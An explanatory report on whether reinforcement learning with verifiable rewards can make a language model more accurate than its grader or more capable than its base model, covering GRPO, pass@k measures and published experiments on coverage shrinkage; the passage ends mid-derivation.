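# Whether reinforcement learning can make a model exceed the signal used to train it

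## What is compared: the reward signal, the base model and the trained model

Reinforcement learning trains a system by scoring what it does and adjusting it so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Developers first pretrain a large language model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a very large body of text. They often then fine-tune it on worked examples, and reinforcement learning follows. In this report, the base model is the model just before reinforcement learning, including any earlier fine-tuning.

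Every source of reward scores is sometimes wrong. Answer keys contain errors, test suites miss cases, and a judge may give a poor answer a high score. People use the word "exceed" for two separate questions. The first is whether the trained model must inherit those mistakes, and the second is whether training adds anything to what the base model could already do with enough attempts. Using evidence about one question to answer the other causes a good deal of confusion.

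### The training loop

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and so to each complete answer. In reinforcement learning, a rule that assigns probabilities to actions is called a policy. Here the model is the policy, and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability it assigns to answer $y$ given prompt $x$, where $\theta$ represents the numbers inside the model that change during training. A verifier is a program or model that checks whether an answer is acceptable. In the simplest case it returns a reward $r$ of 1 or 0, and training adjusts $\theta$ to maximize the expected reward.

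*Tulu 3* (2024), a report on training an open family of language models, introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Until then, developers usually scored answers with a reward model, a second network that predicts which answers people would prefer. RLVR replaces that network with a verification function, such as a check that the final number is right.

A common algorithm for RLVR is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which first appeared in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). An older algorithm, PPO, needs an extra network, typically about as large as the policy, to estimate how well an answer ought to score. GRPO saves that expense by comparing several answers to the same question with each other. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, set out one round of training in four steps:

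1. Draw a group of $G$ answers to one prompt from the current policy.
2. Give each answer $i$ a reward $r_i$.
3. Subtract the group's mean reward and divide by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's advantage, $A_i = (r_i - \text{mean})/\text{std}$.
4. Change $\theta$ so that answers with a positive advantage become more probable and answers with a negative advantage less so, each in proportion to the size of its advantage.

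If two of eight answers are correct, the rewards are two 1s and six 0s, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 0.433$. Each correct answer gets an advantage of $0.75/0.433 \approx +1.73$, and each wrong one gets $-0.25/0.433 \approx -0.58$. The eight advantages sum to zero. If only one answer were correct, its advantage would be about $+2.65$, so a correct answer is reinforced more strongly when correct answers are rare.

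If all eight answers are wrong, or all eight are right, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero, so the group does not change the policy. For this reason, *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) uses a variant of GRPO that keeps only groups with at least one correct and one incorrect answer. The policy therefore learns nothing from a problem it never solves while sampling, although training on other problems may still help it solve that one.

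Suppose the verifier rejects one of the two correct answers because of its unusual format and accepts one of the six wrong ones. The rewards are still two 1s and six 0s, so the advantages take the same two values as before. But one wrong answer now gets $+1.73$ and one right answer gets $-0.58$, and the swap can't be detected from the calculation. Rad and colleagues use the standard names for these errors, calling a wrong answer that the verifier rewards a false positive and a right answer that it doesn't reward a false negative. Some grading faults do no harm. If a grader adds the same bonus to every answer in a group, the mean rises by the same amount, so the advantages don't change.

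Practical versions add a clipping rule, which limits how much the objective can increase from pushing one token's probability further in a single update. Many also subtract a penalty when the policy drifts from a reference copy of itself.

### Where the reward comes from

For mathematics, the reward usually comes from an answer key. A program extracts the model's final answer and checks whether it equals the stored one, ignoring the reasoning. Zhu and Kang (2026) point out in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* that the stored answer may be wrong or the program may be faulty. They sampled 20 stored answers from a published dataset in which all were supposed to be incorrect, and found that 8 were correct. In some cases the problem had several valid answers and the original key listed only one. In others the comparison program had failed to recognize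 the same value in a different notation.

For programming, the verifier runs the model's code against unit tests, which are small checks that a given input produces the expected output. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced a widely used set of 164 programming problems with an average of 7.7 tests each. Passing eight tests is good evidence that a short function works, but weaker evidence that a long program does. Rad and colleagues expect tests to become less complete and less faithful as problems get harder.

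Many tasks have no single right answer to store and no test to run. A reply to a medical question can be accurate and still omit the one warning that matters. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, turned to rubrics for such tasks: lists of criteria written for the particular prompt, which a judge model marks one by one. Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, give the formula that turns the marks into a reward. If criterion $j$ has weight $w_j$, and the verdict $v_j$ is 1 when the judge finds the criterion met and 0 otherwise, then

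$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j v_j}{\sum_{j:\,w_j>0} w_j}$$

A rubric can give negative weights to things a good answer should avoid. Suppose a rubric gives 5 points for naming the likely cause, 3 for advising a visit to a doctor, and −4 for recommending a dose without asking about other medicines. An answer that names the cause but recommends a dose without asking earns $(5-4)/8 = 0.125$. One that names the cause and advises a visit to a doctor earns $8/8 = 1$. If the judge overlooks the dose in the first answer, its reward rises from 0.125 to 0.625, so an error on one heavily weighted criterion can change the reward more than several errors on lightly weighted ones.

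The reward can also come from the model itself. The algorithm treats the most frequent answer in the group as correct, although nobody has checked it, and rewards the samples that agree with it. Such an unchecked answer is called a pseudo-label.

### Measuring a model over many samples

Because a policy is a set of probabilities, the same model can fail a problem on one attempt and solve it on the next. Several measures deal with this, and they can give very different pictures of the same samples. Here are eight invented answers to a problem whose correct answer is 12, with scores from an equally invented reward model:

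| Sample | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | 15 | 12 | 15 | 9 | 12 | 20 | 15 | 10 |
| Correct | no | yes | no | no | yes | no | no | no |
| Score | 0.61 | 0.83 | 0.58 | 0.20 | 0.47 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.12 |

Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. Drawing exactly $k$ answers per problem gives a jumpy estimate, so Chen and colleagues draw a larger number $n$, count the correct ones, $c$, and compute

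$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

averaged over the problems. The fraction is the proportion of all possible sets of $k$ answers, chosen from the $n$, that contain no correct one. With $n = 8$ and $c = 2$, pass@1 is 0.25, pass@2 is $1 - 15/28 \approx 0.46$, pass@4 is $1 - 15/70 \approx 0.79$, and pass@8 is 1. A tempting shortcut is to take the success rate of 0.25 and compute $1 - 0.75^4 \approx 0.68$ for $k = 4$. Chen and colleagues show that this shortcut is biased. It behaves as though the same failed sample could turn up twice among the four.

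Maj@n is the accuracy of the most frequent answer among $n$ samples. In the table, 15 appears three times and 12 only twice, so the vote returns 15, which is wrong, and maj@8 is 0 on this problem. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method, based on the idea that correct lines of reasoning tend to reach the same answer more often than incorrect ones do. This often holds. With 40 samples per problem, voting raised the accuracy of PaLM-540B, a large Google model, on grade-school word problems from 56.5% to 74.4%. When enough samples give the same wrong answer, as the three 15s do here, voting is less accurate than picking a sample at random.

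Best-of-n keeps the sample that a verifier or reward model scores highest. In the table, it keeps sample 2, which is correct. Without sample 2, it would keep sample 6, which is wrong, even though the correct sample 5 would still be available. Best-of-n therefore depends on the scorer as much as on the model, and *Limits and Gains of Test-Time Scaling in Vision-Language Reasoning* (2025) recommends majority voting when the reward model is too noisy to help.

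Voting and selection can only return an answer that was sampled, so pass@k is an upper bound on the accuracy of both at the same number of samples. Chen and colleagues describe it as best-of-k in which an oracle that knows the unit tests picks the sample. Accuracy can fall far below this bound. Their code model Codex-S solved 37.7% of the problems with one sample each. With 100 samples per problem, at least one sample passed the tests on 77.5% of the problems, but choosing the sample to which the model itself gave the highest average log-probability solved only 44.5%.

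A model's coverage is the set of problems it can solve within a stated number of samples. The number has to be stated because, as Qu (2026) notes in *Primitives and Paths*, finite sampling cannot distinguish a solution of zero probability from one of very small probability. If a model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, a run of 256 samples will miss the solution about 97 times in 100. Coverage also depends on the sampling settings. For one of their smaller models, Chen and colleagues found that a low temperature, which makes the output less varied, was best for pass@1 and a high temperature was best for pass@100.

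### Five meanings of "exceed"

With these measures in hand, the claim that a trained model exceeds something can take at least five forms.

| The model exceeds | What it has to beat | What a test requires |
|---|---|---|
| its verifier | the accuracy of the verifier's own verdicts | a reference more reliable than the verifier |
| its training data | the accuracy of the labels or sample outputs it learned from | corrected labels |
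| the base model on one sample | the base model's pass@1 | one answer from each, or an average over several |
| the base model with voting or selection | the base model's maj@n or best-of-n | $n$ base-model samples per problem |
| the base model's coverage | the base model's failure on particular problems in $k$ attempts | many samples per problem, with $k$ stated |

A model can be more accurate than the answer key in its training data. Suppose a key to 100 problems has 10 wrong entries, and a model answers 95 of the problems correctly, including all 90 for which the key is right. Marked by that key, the model scores only 90, unless some of its five mistakes match the key's. A second model that had memorised the whole key would score 100 but be right on only 90. A reward based on this key would rank the less accurate model higher, and only someone with a better key could find this out. Real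 training data can contain many such errors. Zhu and Kang checked 600 entries from the training part of BIRD, a dataset of questions paired with database queries, and found that 372 needed correction.

A verifier that judges answers is harder to compare with a model than one that stores them, because a judge's accuracy is the share of its verdicts that are right, while the model's is the share of questions it answers correctly. A judge can be good at spotting bad answers to questions it could not answer itself. One alternative is to have the judge answer the same questions and compare its answers with the model's. Both approaches require a way to determine which answers are correct. Plesner and colleagues distinguish the verifier that supplies rewards in training from stronger "golden" verifiers that score the finished model, and both from an oracle that is always right, which nobody has.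 Their golden verifiers are themselves language models, so a high score from them shows that a better judge agrees with the model's answers, but doesn't prove that those answers are correct.

A trained model can solve a problem that the base model never solved and still have lower pass@k overall, if it has lost more problems than it gained. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, list the problems solved within one stretch of about fifty programming tasks. The base model solved 23. The trained model solved 19 of those and one new problem, for a total of 20.

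A made-up case shows how one training run can pass one of these tests and fail others. The base model answers problem A correctly half the time, and its errors are scattered over many different answers. It answers problem B correctly 5% of the time, and most of its errors are the same wrong answer. After training, the model answers A correctly 98% of the time and never answers B correctly.

| | Base model | Trained model |
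|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy on one sample | 27.5% | 49% |
| Average accuracy with a vote over 64 samples | about 50% | about 50% |
| Average pass@64 | about 98% | 50% |

With one sample, the trained model does far better than the base model. A vote among the base model's samples matches it, because the correct answer turns up half the time and gets more votes than any of the scattered wrong answers. With 64 attempts, the base model nearly always finds a solution to B, which the trained model no longer finds. Real models can behave similarly. Yue and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on competition mathematics. After 450 steps, its pass@1 on held-out problems had risen from 10.2% to 28.3%, while its pass@256 had fallen from 69.1% to 63.9%.

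Zhu and Kang removed the accidentally correct entries from the dataset of wrong answers and trained a mathematics model on the remaining 12,769 problems, whose stored answers were all wrong. With one attempt per problem, the trained model still beat its base model. It was also more accurate than its training labels, but a single right answer was enough for that because none of the labels were correct. With more than one attempt, it fell below the base model by up to 6.1%. It also did no better than a model rewarded only for putting its final answer in the required box, which suggests that the gain with one attempt had little to do with mathematics.

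### Three positions

Yue and colleagues hold that current RLVR only shifts probability toward solutions the base model could already reach, an effect often called sharpening. Rad and colleagues hold that training can average out a grader's errors, so a verifier that is more likely to accept a right answer than a wrong one leads to the same final accuracy as a perfect verifier, but more slowly. Yuan, Chen and colleagues, in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, hold that reinforcement learning can build new abilities by combining old ones. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* supports this view with a small model that, after reinforcement learning, solved held-out problems its pretrained version rarely solved even with far more samples.

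Reweighting and new abilities are rival accounts of how the trained model relates to its base model. The averaging of errors concerns how the trained model relates to the grader, so it is compatible with either account. Rad and colleagues accept a version of the reweighting view, because in their equations a correct solution that starts with zero probability stays at zero however good the verifier is. Qu doubts that the dispute over the base model has one answer for all cases. In Qu's view, the outcome depends on whether the base model already produces whole solutions often enough for training to find them, has only the component skills, or lacks some of those skills too.

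## The case that training only reweights what the base model can do

Reinforcement learning can only reinforce solutions that the model writes itself, because training shows it no others. The view that training only reweights what the base model can do starts from this fact, which leads to an exact result for one common training objective.

### The best possible reweighting

The objective is the expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from the base model. With $\pi_0$ for the base model and $\pi$ for the policy in training,

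$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0),\qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}$$

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as they move apart. The number $\beta$ sets the price of moving. To find the best policy, bring the reward inside the logarithm:

$$J(\pi)=-\beta\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}$$

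The denominator looks like a probability distribution, except that it doesn't add up to 1. Dividing it by its own sum, $Z(x)$, repairs that and defines a new policy:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_y \pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The objective then becomes $J(\pi)=\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the KL divergence is zero when $\pi=\pi^*$ and positive otherwise, so $\pi^*$ is the optimum. It is the base model's distribution with each answer's probability reweighted according to its reward. If the base model gives an answer zero probability, the optimum does too, however high the reward.

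Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash*, prove this result for rewards of 1 and 0. Training then multiplies the probability of every correct answer by the same factor, so their relative probabilities stay the same, and the odds of success rise by a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$. With $\beta=0.2$, the odds rise by a factor of about 148, which raises a 2% success rate to 75%.

Read literally, the theorem rules out very little. As Wu and colleagues note, a language model gives every token some positive probability, so every answer it can write starts with a probability above zero. Many training runs also leave out the KL penalty. A more practical version of the argument can be based on sampling.

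Suppose a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts. A group of 16 samples contains a success with probability $1-0.999^{16}$, or about 1.6%. In the other 98.4% of groups, every sample is wrong, so the advantages are all zero. It would take about 63 groups, on average, to get one with a success. A single success in a group has an advantage of about +3.9, so the difficulty is in finding it rather than learning from it. Yue and colleagues give rough limits on their project page. If the base model has a 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000 chance of the right answer, reinforcement learning might find it with millions of samples. At 1 in 10 billion, they think success is extremely unlikely.

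Both versions of the argument apply to one problem at a time. A real network uses the same parameters for every problem, so an update on one problem can raise or lower the chance of solving another.

### Crossing curves

Yue and colleagues looked for this limit in trained models. Their paper, a runner-up for best paper at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, covers three kinds of task:

| Task | Base models | Trained versions | Tests |
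|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Qwen2.5 (7B, 14B, 32B), Qwen2.5-Math-7B, LLaMA-3.1-8B | SimpleRLZoo, Oat-Zero, DAPO | GSM8K, MATH500, Minerva, OlympiadBench, AIME 2024, AMC 2023 |
| Programming | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Code-R1, DeepCoder | LiveCodeBench, HumanEval+, MBPP+ |
| Problems with images | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | trained with EasyR1 | MathVista, MathVision |

The main mathematics comparison used models from the SimpleRLZoo project, which had applied GRPO directly to pretrained models and rewarded only correct answers. Yue and colleagues gave both models in each pair the same prompt, without worked examples. They sampled at a temperature of 0.6 from the most likely tokens that together make up 95% of the probability, and allowed up to 16,384 tokens per answer. The largest $k$ was 128 on most of the mathematics tests and 1,024 on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023, two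 small sets of contest problems.

On every mathematics test, the trained model led at small $k$, but the base model overtook it somewhere in the tens or hundreds of samples. On Minerva, a set of 272 university-level questions, the 32B base model led its trained version by about 9 percentage points, or roughly 24 questions, at $k=128$. On AIME 2024, an RL-trained model began nearly 30 points ahead and still lost its lead. The programming and image tests gave similar curves. Correct final answers can be lucky guesses, so the researchers read the reasoning behind the rarest successes on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. The base model had produced at least one sound derivation for 24 of the 25 problems they checked.

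Such curves can cross in a hypothetical example with only two problems. The base model solves the first with probability 0.3 and the second with probability 0.02. After training, the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.

| Average pass@k | k = 1 | k = 4 | k = 16 | k = 64 | k = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.16 | 0.42 | 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.997 |
| Trained model | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

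With one sample per problem, the trained model is almost three times as accurate as the base model, but the base model overtakes it at seven samples. Yue and colleagues found that training also raised success rates on some real problems and lowered them on others. After training, Qwen2.5-7B had more Minerva questions with success rates near 1, fewer with rates of 0.1 or 0.2, and more with a rate of exactly 0. On AIME 2024, the base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The trained model solved 19, all of which the base model also solved.

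In the invented example, the ideal reweighting would instead improve pass@k at every $k$. Raising the success rate on the first problem from 0.3 to 0.9 multiplies the odds of success by 21, and the same factor would raise the second problem's rate from 0.02 to 0.3. Wu and colleagues prove more generally that, with correct rewards, the optimum derived above never has a lower expected pass@k than the base model. So if the base model really leads at large $k$, training has done some damage in addition to the reweighting.

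### Whether the solutions were already there

Two models can solve the same problems in different ways, so Yue and colleagues compared the solutions themselves using perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. Low perplexity means that a model gives a text high probability. They picked two AIME 2024 problems at random and drew 16 answers to each from Qwen2.5-7B and 16 from its trained version. The base model's perplexity on the trained model's answers fell in the lower part of the range for its own answers. The trained model's answers therefore resembled those the base model was most likely to write.

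This is fairly thin evidence that all of the trained model's reasoning was already present in the base model. The sample is small, and an average over tokens can hide one decisive step. In an answer of 1,000 tokens, replacing a near-certain token with one that has a one-in-a-million probability raises the perplexity by only about 1.4%.

Yue and colleagues also ran their own training to find out whether the choice of algorithm mattered. They started from Qwen2.5-7B and trained it with six algorithms on 2,000 competition problems, sampling eight answers per prompt and leaving out the KL penalty. They then measured a "sampling efficiency gap", the base model's pass@256 minus the trained model's pass@1. These are the results on 821 held-out problems, in percent, with the gap worked out from the other columns:

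| Model | pass@1 | pass@256 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2 | 69.1 | 58.9 |
| GRPO | 25.1 | 68.3 | 44.0 |
| PPO | 26.8 | 69.2 | 42.3 |
| ReMax | 23.8 | 67.5 | 45.3 |
| RLOO | 28.1 | 69.2 | 41.0 |
| Reinforce++ | 28.0 | 69.7 | 41.1 |
| DAPO | 26.5 | 67.0 | 42.6 |

Every algorithm left a gap of more than 40 points, so none came close to making the base model's occasional successes reliable. But the measure uses the base model's pass@256 as the ceiling, and the dispute is about whether it is one. The table also shows very little loss of coverage, and three of the six trained models have a slightly higher pass@256 than the base model.

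The clear losses in coverage came with longer training. The GRPO figures in the table are from step 150, and most of the fall in coverage by step 450 came after that point. Between steps 150 and 450, pass@1 rose from 26.1% to 42.5% on the training problems, but by only about 3 points on the held-out ones. Much of the later training therefore improved the model on the training problems while reducing its coverage elsewhere. Sampling 32 answers per prompt during training helped a little, as did raising the trained model's temperature until its output was as varied as the base model's, but neither changed the outcome.

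Distillation, in which a model learns to imitate solutions written by a stronger one, gave a different result. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which learned from the solutions of the much larger DeepSeek-R1, stayed well above its base model along the whole pass@k curve. This shows that the test can detect wider coverage when a model has it. It also fits the argument about sampling, since distillation supplies solutions that the student would rarely or never have written.

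### Larger sampling budgets

A thousand samples may still be too few to establish what a base model can do. Wu and colleagues took up to 8,192 samples per math question and up to 16,384 on some puzzles, then compared the base and trained models question by question. They counted a question as gained if only the trained model ever solved it, and as lost if only the base model did.

The comparison's main subject was ProRL, a recipe for unusually long reinforcement learning that takes several measures to keep the model exploring. ProRL's second 1.5B model and its base model both solved 2,388 questions, and neither solved another 793. The trained model gained 48 questions that the base model had not solved and lost 175 that it had. Losses outnumbered gains for all eight trained models in the comparison, although often by narrow margins. One 14B model, for example, gained 16 questions and lost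 23. Luck can determine whether a model solves a question that it very rarely gets right, but it should produce about as many gains as losses. It could therefore explain the 14B model's result, but hardly the much larger gap for the ProRL model.

Training mostly made the model more reliable on puzzles the base model could already sometimes solve. On a hard set of graph-colouring puzzles, the base model was right 12% of the time on one attempt and ProRL 96% of the time, yet both solved every puzzle within 2,048 attempts. On a puzzle about counting animals' legs, ProRL scored 28% on one attempt and the base model 4%, but after 1,024 attempts ProRL had reached 30% and the base model 40%. ProRL kept its lead on a few puzzles however many attempts were allowed. The main evidence for the rival view comes from tasks on which the base model rarely or never succeeds.

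ProRL's answers also became less varied, even though its wording became more varied. Wu and colleagues measured entropy, which is higher when probability is spread more evenly over the options. Across five mathematics tests, the entropy of the final answers fell from 1.30 to 0.66, while the entropy of the individual token choices rose from 0.44 to 0.52. A model can therefore seem to explore more from one word to the next while it settles on fewer answers.

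In another experiment, Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on one dataset in two ways, by reinforcement learning with DAPO and by ordinary fine-tuning on solutions. With one attempt per question, the DAPO model scored 40.8% on Minerva and the fine-tuned model 36.0%. With 256 attempts, the fine-tuned model solved 66.9% of the questions, the base model 63.2% and the DAPO model 55.2%. Both methods used the same starting model and dataset, so those cannot explain why only the DAPO model solved fewer questions than the base model.

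Work from 2026 repeats the pattern, with exceptions. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning raised the pass@1 of Qwen3-14B by 2.1 points and lowered its pass@64 from 0.667 to 0.633. On a test of 30 problems, that drop in pass@64 would amount to a single problem. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) found that ordinary RLVR lowered pass@256 slightly on average but raised it for some pairs of model and test. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), reinforcement learning lowered pass@32 when it followed supervised fine-tuning and raised it when applied directly to a pretrained model. The increase doesn't necessarily contradict Yue and colleagues, because 32 samples may be too few for the base model to overtake the trained one. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked problems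 that the base model had failed to solve in 256 attempts. Some became solvable during training, although losses on other problems increasingly offset these gains.

### Why coverage shrinks

If ideal reweighting can't lower pass@k, something else has to explain the losses. Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, trace them to the parameters that all problems share. Suppose one small update trains on answer $y$ to problem $x$, with advantage $A$ and learning rate $\eta$. The effect on the log-probability of another answer $y'$ to another problem $x'$ is approximately

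$$\Delta\log\pi(y'\mid x')\approx\eta\,A\;\nabla_\theta\log\pi(y\mid x)\cdot\nabla_\theta\log\pi(y'\mid x')$$

The dot product compares the directions in which the parameters would have to move to make each answer more likely. If those directions conflict, reinforcing a correct answer to the first problem makes a correct answer to the second less likely. The authors call this negative interference.

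They measured it by storing four of the base model's answers to each training prompt and tracking their probabilities during training. The correct answers became steadily less likely. Pass@256, averaged over four mathematics tests, fell below the base model's after about 300 steps. Pairs of checkpoints with more interference between them also showed larger drops in pass@128. That correlation is weaker evidence than it seems about why the model lost coverage, because a fall in coverage consists mostly of known correct answers becoming less likely.

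Training tends to make the model worse at problems it rarely solved before. An answer can affect training only if the model samples it, so its expected effect is proportional to its probability. Most updates therefore come from problems the model often solves, and rarely solved problems produce few updates of their own to offset the interference from those updates. Penalizing wrong answers doesn't help much, because most of the probability taken from a wrong answer goes to whichever answer was already most likely, right or wrong.

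Nguyen and colleagues found an example of this reweighting in the Qwen2.5-Math models, which solve some problems by writing code and others in ordinary language. Ordinary language worked better on the training problems, and training made the model use it more. Code had been more accurate on the Minerva benchmark, and performance there fell as the model used it less.

The KL penalty does little to stop the model from forgetting the base model's answers. When Yue and colleagues added a small one, pass@1 hardly changed and pass@128 ended up much lower than without it. This may be because the penalty weights each answer by the trained policy's probability, so an answer that the policy has almost stopped giving adds almost nothing to the penalty. Nguyen and colleagues reversed the direction of the divergence, so that forgetting the base model's answers is penalized heavily, and trained only on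 problems where the model's most likely answer was wrong. They compared this method with GRPO on three models and four tests, using 256 or 1,024 samples. GRPO ended below the base model in 10 of the 12 cases, and their method ended above the base model in 9, with similar accuracy on one sample.

*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) supports the same diagnosis with three repetitions of its main experiment. The problems at risk were those the base model solved only occasionally, and the paper's remedy is to keep the policy close to the base model on those problems. Shrinkage therefore seems to be a flaw in common training methods, and better methods can at least partly avoid it. Eliminating shrinkage would not refute the reweighting view, since ideal reweighting also raises pass@k.

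### How much of the gain is formatting

Some of what training adds may have little to do with reasoning. If a verifier only accepts answers inside a required tag, a model that reaches the right number but omits the tag gets no reward. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) separated reasoning from formatting by grading each answer twice. Strict grading required the right answer in the required format, while lenient grading accepted the right answer in any format. Reinforcement learning raised the strict accuracy of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct from 5.0% to 17.5%, but its lenient accuracy only from 27.5% to 30.8%. The share of answers in a valid format rose from 9.2% to 53.3%.

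They then examined the model's internal activity with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks it into features people can often interpret. The features that training had strengthened responded mostly to arithmetic signs, paragraph breaks and the markers around formulas. When the researchers added these features to the base model's activity, its strict accuracy rose to 19.2%, about the same as the trained model's.

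On easy problems, worked examples in the prompt can raise a base model's accuracy almost as much as training does. On GSM8K, they raised one base model's accuracy from 39.6% to 74.8%, and the trained model scored 76.0% without them. On the harder MATH500 test, they raised it from 36.0% to only 45.2%, while the trained model scored 61.4%. Formatting can also distort coverage comparisons. Wu and colleagues had to loosen the answer rules on their puzzles because the base model often wrote its answers in a form that the verifier didn't accept.

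Du and colleagues also tested whether the base model could already solve problems that it seemed to learn through training. They took 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong when it always chose the most likely token, and that it got right after training. With 64 samples per problem, the base model solved all 29. This is not very surprising, because it already solved these problems 23.5% of the time on a single sample. The result shows that a change from wrong to right on one attempt is not evidence of a new ability, but it doesn't show what happens on problems the base model almost never solves.

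Longer training did bring a modest gain beyond formatting. After 2,000 more steps at a constant learning rate, lenient accuracy rose from 30.0% to 40.8%. The team also found a set of features that the trained model needed for arithmetic. Removing them cut its lenient accuracy on GSM8K from 35.8% to 24.2%. But activating them in the base model recovered only about 6 of the 34 points that training had added in that comparison, so some of the improvement depends on more than switching on a few features.

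### What Yue and colleagues do not claim

Yue and colleagues don't claim that reinforcement learning can't produce reasoning beyond the base model. On their project page, they write that they are "not making such a strong claim", and that larger models and more training data might change the outcome. They also describe reinforcement learning as useful in practice, because it gets good answers from fewer samples. In their NeurIPS talk, they limit the conclusion to current RLVR in the open-source community. They add that a preliminary test on Magistral-Medium, a reasoning model from 2025 that they considered near the frontier, gave the same result.

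Yue and colleagues go further elsewhere on the page, saying that if the base model can't solve a problem, the trained model can't either, although their own list of programming tasks contains an exception. Whether a model counts as unable to solve a problem also depends on how many attempts it gets. The developers of AceReason-Nemotron, another model trained by reinforcement learning, had reported four AIME 2024 problems that it solved and its base model did not solve in 64 samples. When Yue and colleagues kept sampling, the base model solved three of the four within 1,024 attempts and the last after 5,120.

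Reinforcement learning has taken programs well beyond their starting point in other domains, most famously in Go, where they found strategies no one had taught them. Yue and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the number of possible outputs, which they put at roughly $10^{768}$ for Go and $10^{10{,}000}$ for language models. Random exploration almost never produces a rewarded answer in a space that large, so training has to rely on answers that pretraining has already made likely. They suggest that better exploration, feedback on intermediate steps and interaction with tools might reduce that dependence.

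## The case that a model can become more accurate than its grader

The ideal reweighting described above assumes correct rewards. Rad and colleagues argue that training can also average out a grader's errors, because the grader's small preference for correct answers compounds as training applies it repeatedly.

### A small preference, repeated

Suppose a grader accepts 70% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones. On an even mix of the two, 65% of its verdicts are right. If a model with 50% accuracy writes 100 answers, the grader accepts 35 of the 50 correct ones and 20 of the 50 wrong ones. If the model then learns to answer in those proportions, its odds of being correct rise from 1 to 35/20, or 1.75. Each further round multiplies the odds by 1.75.

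| Round | Model's accuracy | Accuracy of the grader's verdicts | Share of answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 65% | 55% |
| 1 | 64% | 66% | 59% |
| 2 | 75% | 68% | 63% |
| 3 | 84% | 68% | 65% |
| 4 | 90% | 69% | 67% |
| 5 | 94% | 69% | 68% |

The model becomes more accurate than the grader in the second round. The grader does not change, and its verdicts become slightly more accurate only because a larger share of the answers are correct, and it grades correct answers more reliably than wrong ones. Five rounds have the same effect as making each answer pass five independent checks. A correct answer passes all five 16.8% of the time and a wrong one 1.0% of the time, so even a poor check becomes strict when repeated. A developer who watched only the share of accepted answers would miss most of this progress, because that share rises from 55% to 68% while the model's error rate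 falls from 50% to 6%.

### Why the sign of J decides the direction

GRPO adjusts probabilities gradually instead of discarding answers. To work out its effect, Rad and colleagues first reduce the model to two outcomes, a correct answer and a wrong one. Let $p$ be the probability of a wrong answer, set by a single adjustable number $z$ through $p=1/(1+e^{-z})$. An update changes $z$ in proportion to an answer's advantage times the derivative of that answer's log-probability. The derivative is $1-p$ for a wrong answer and $-p$ for a correct one. Wrong answers turn up with probability $p$ and correct ones with probability $1-p$, so the average change is

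$$\Delta z\;\propto\;p(1-p)\,\bar A_{\text{wrong}}-(1-p)\,p\,\bar A_{\text{correct}}=-p(1-p)\left(\bar A_{\text{correct}}-\bar A_{\text{wrong}}\right)$$

where $\bar A$ is the average advantage of each kind of answer. The average reward of a correct answer is the rate at which the verifier accepts correct answers, known as the true positive rate (TPR). For a wrong answer it is the false positive rate (FPR). GRPO subtracts the same mean from both and divides both by the same standard deviation $\sigma$, so the two advantages differ by

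$$\bar A_{\text{correct}}-\bar A_{\text{wrong}}=\frac{\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR}}{\sigma}=\frac{J}{\sigma}$$

The difference $J$ is Youden's index, which dates from 1950. It is 1 for a perfect verifier, 0 for one that accepts right and wrong answers equally often, and negative for one that prefers wrong answers. Finally, a small change in $z$ changes $p$ by $p(1-p)$ times as much. With learning rate $\eta$, this gives

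$$\frac{dp}{dt}=-\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

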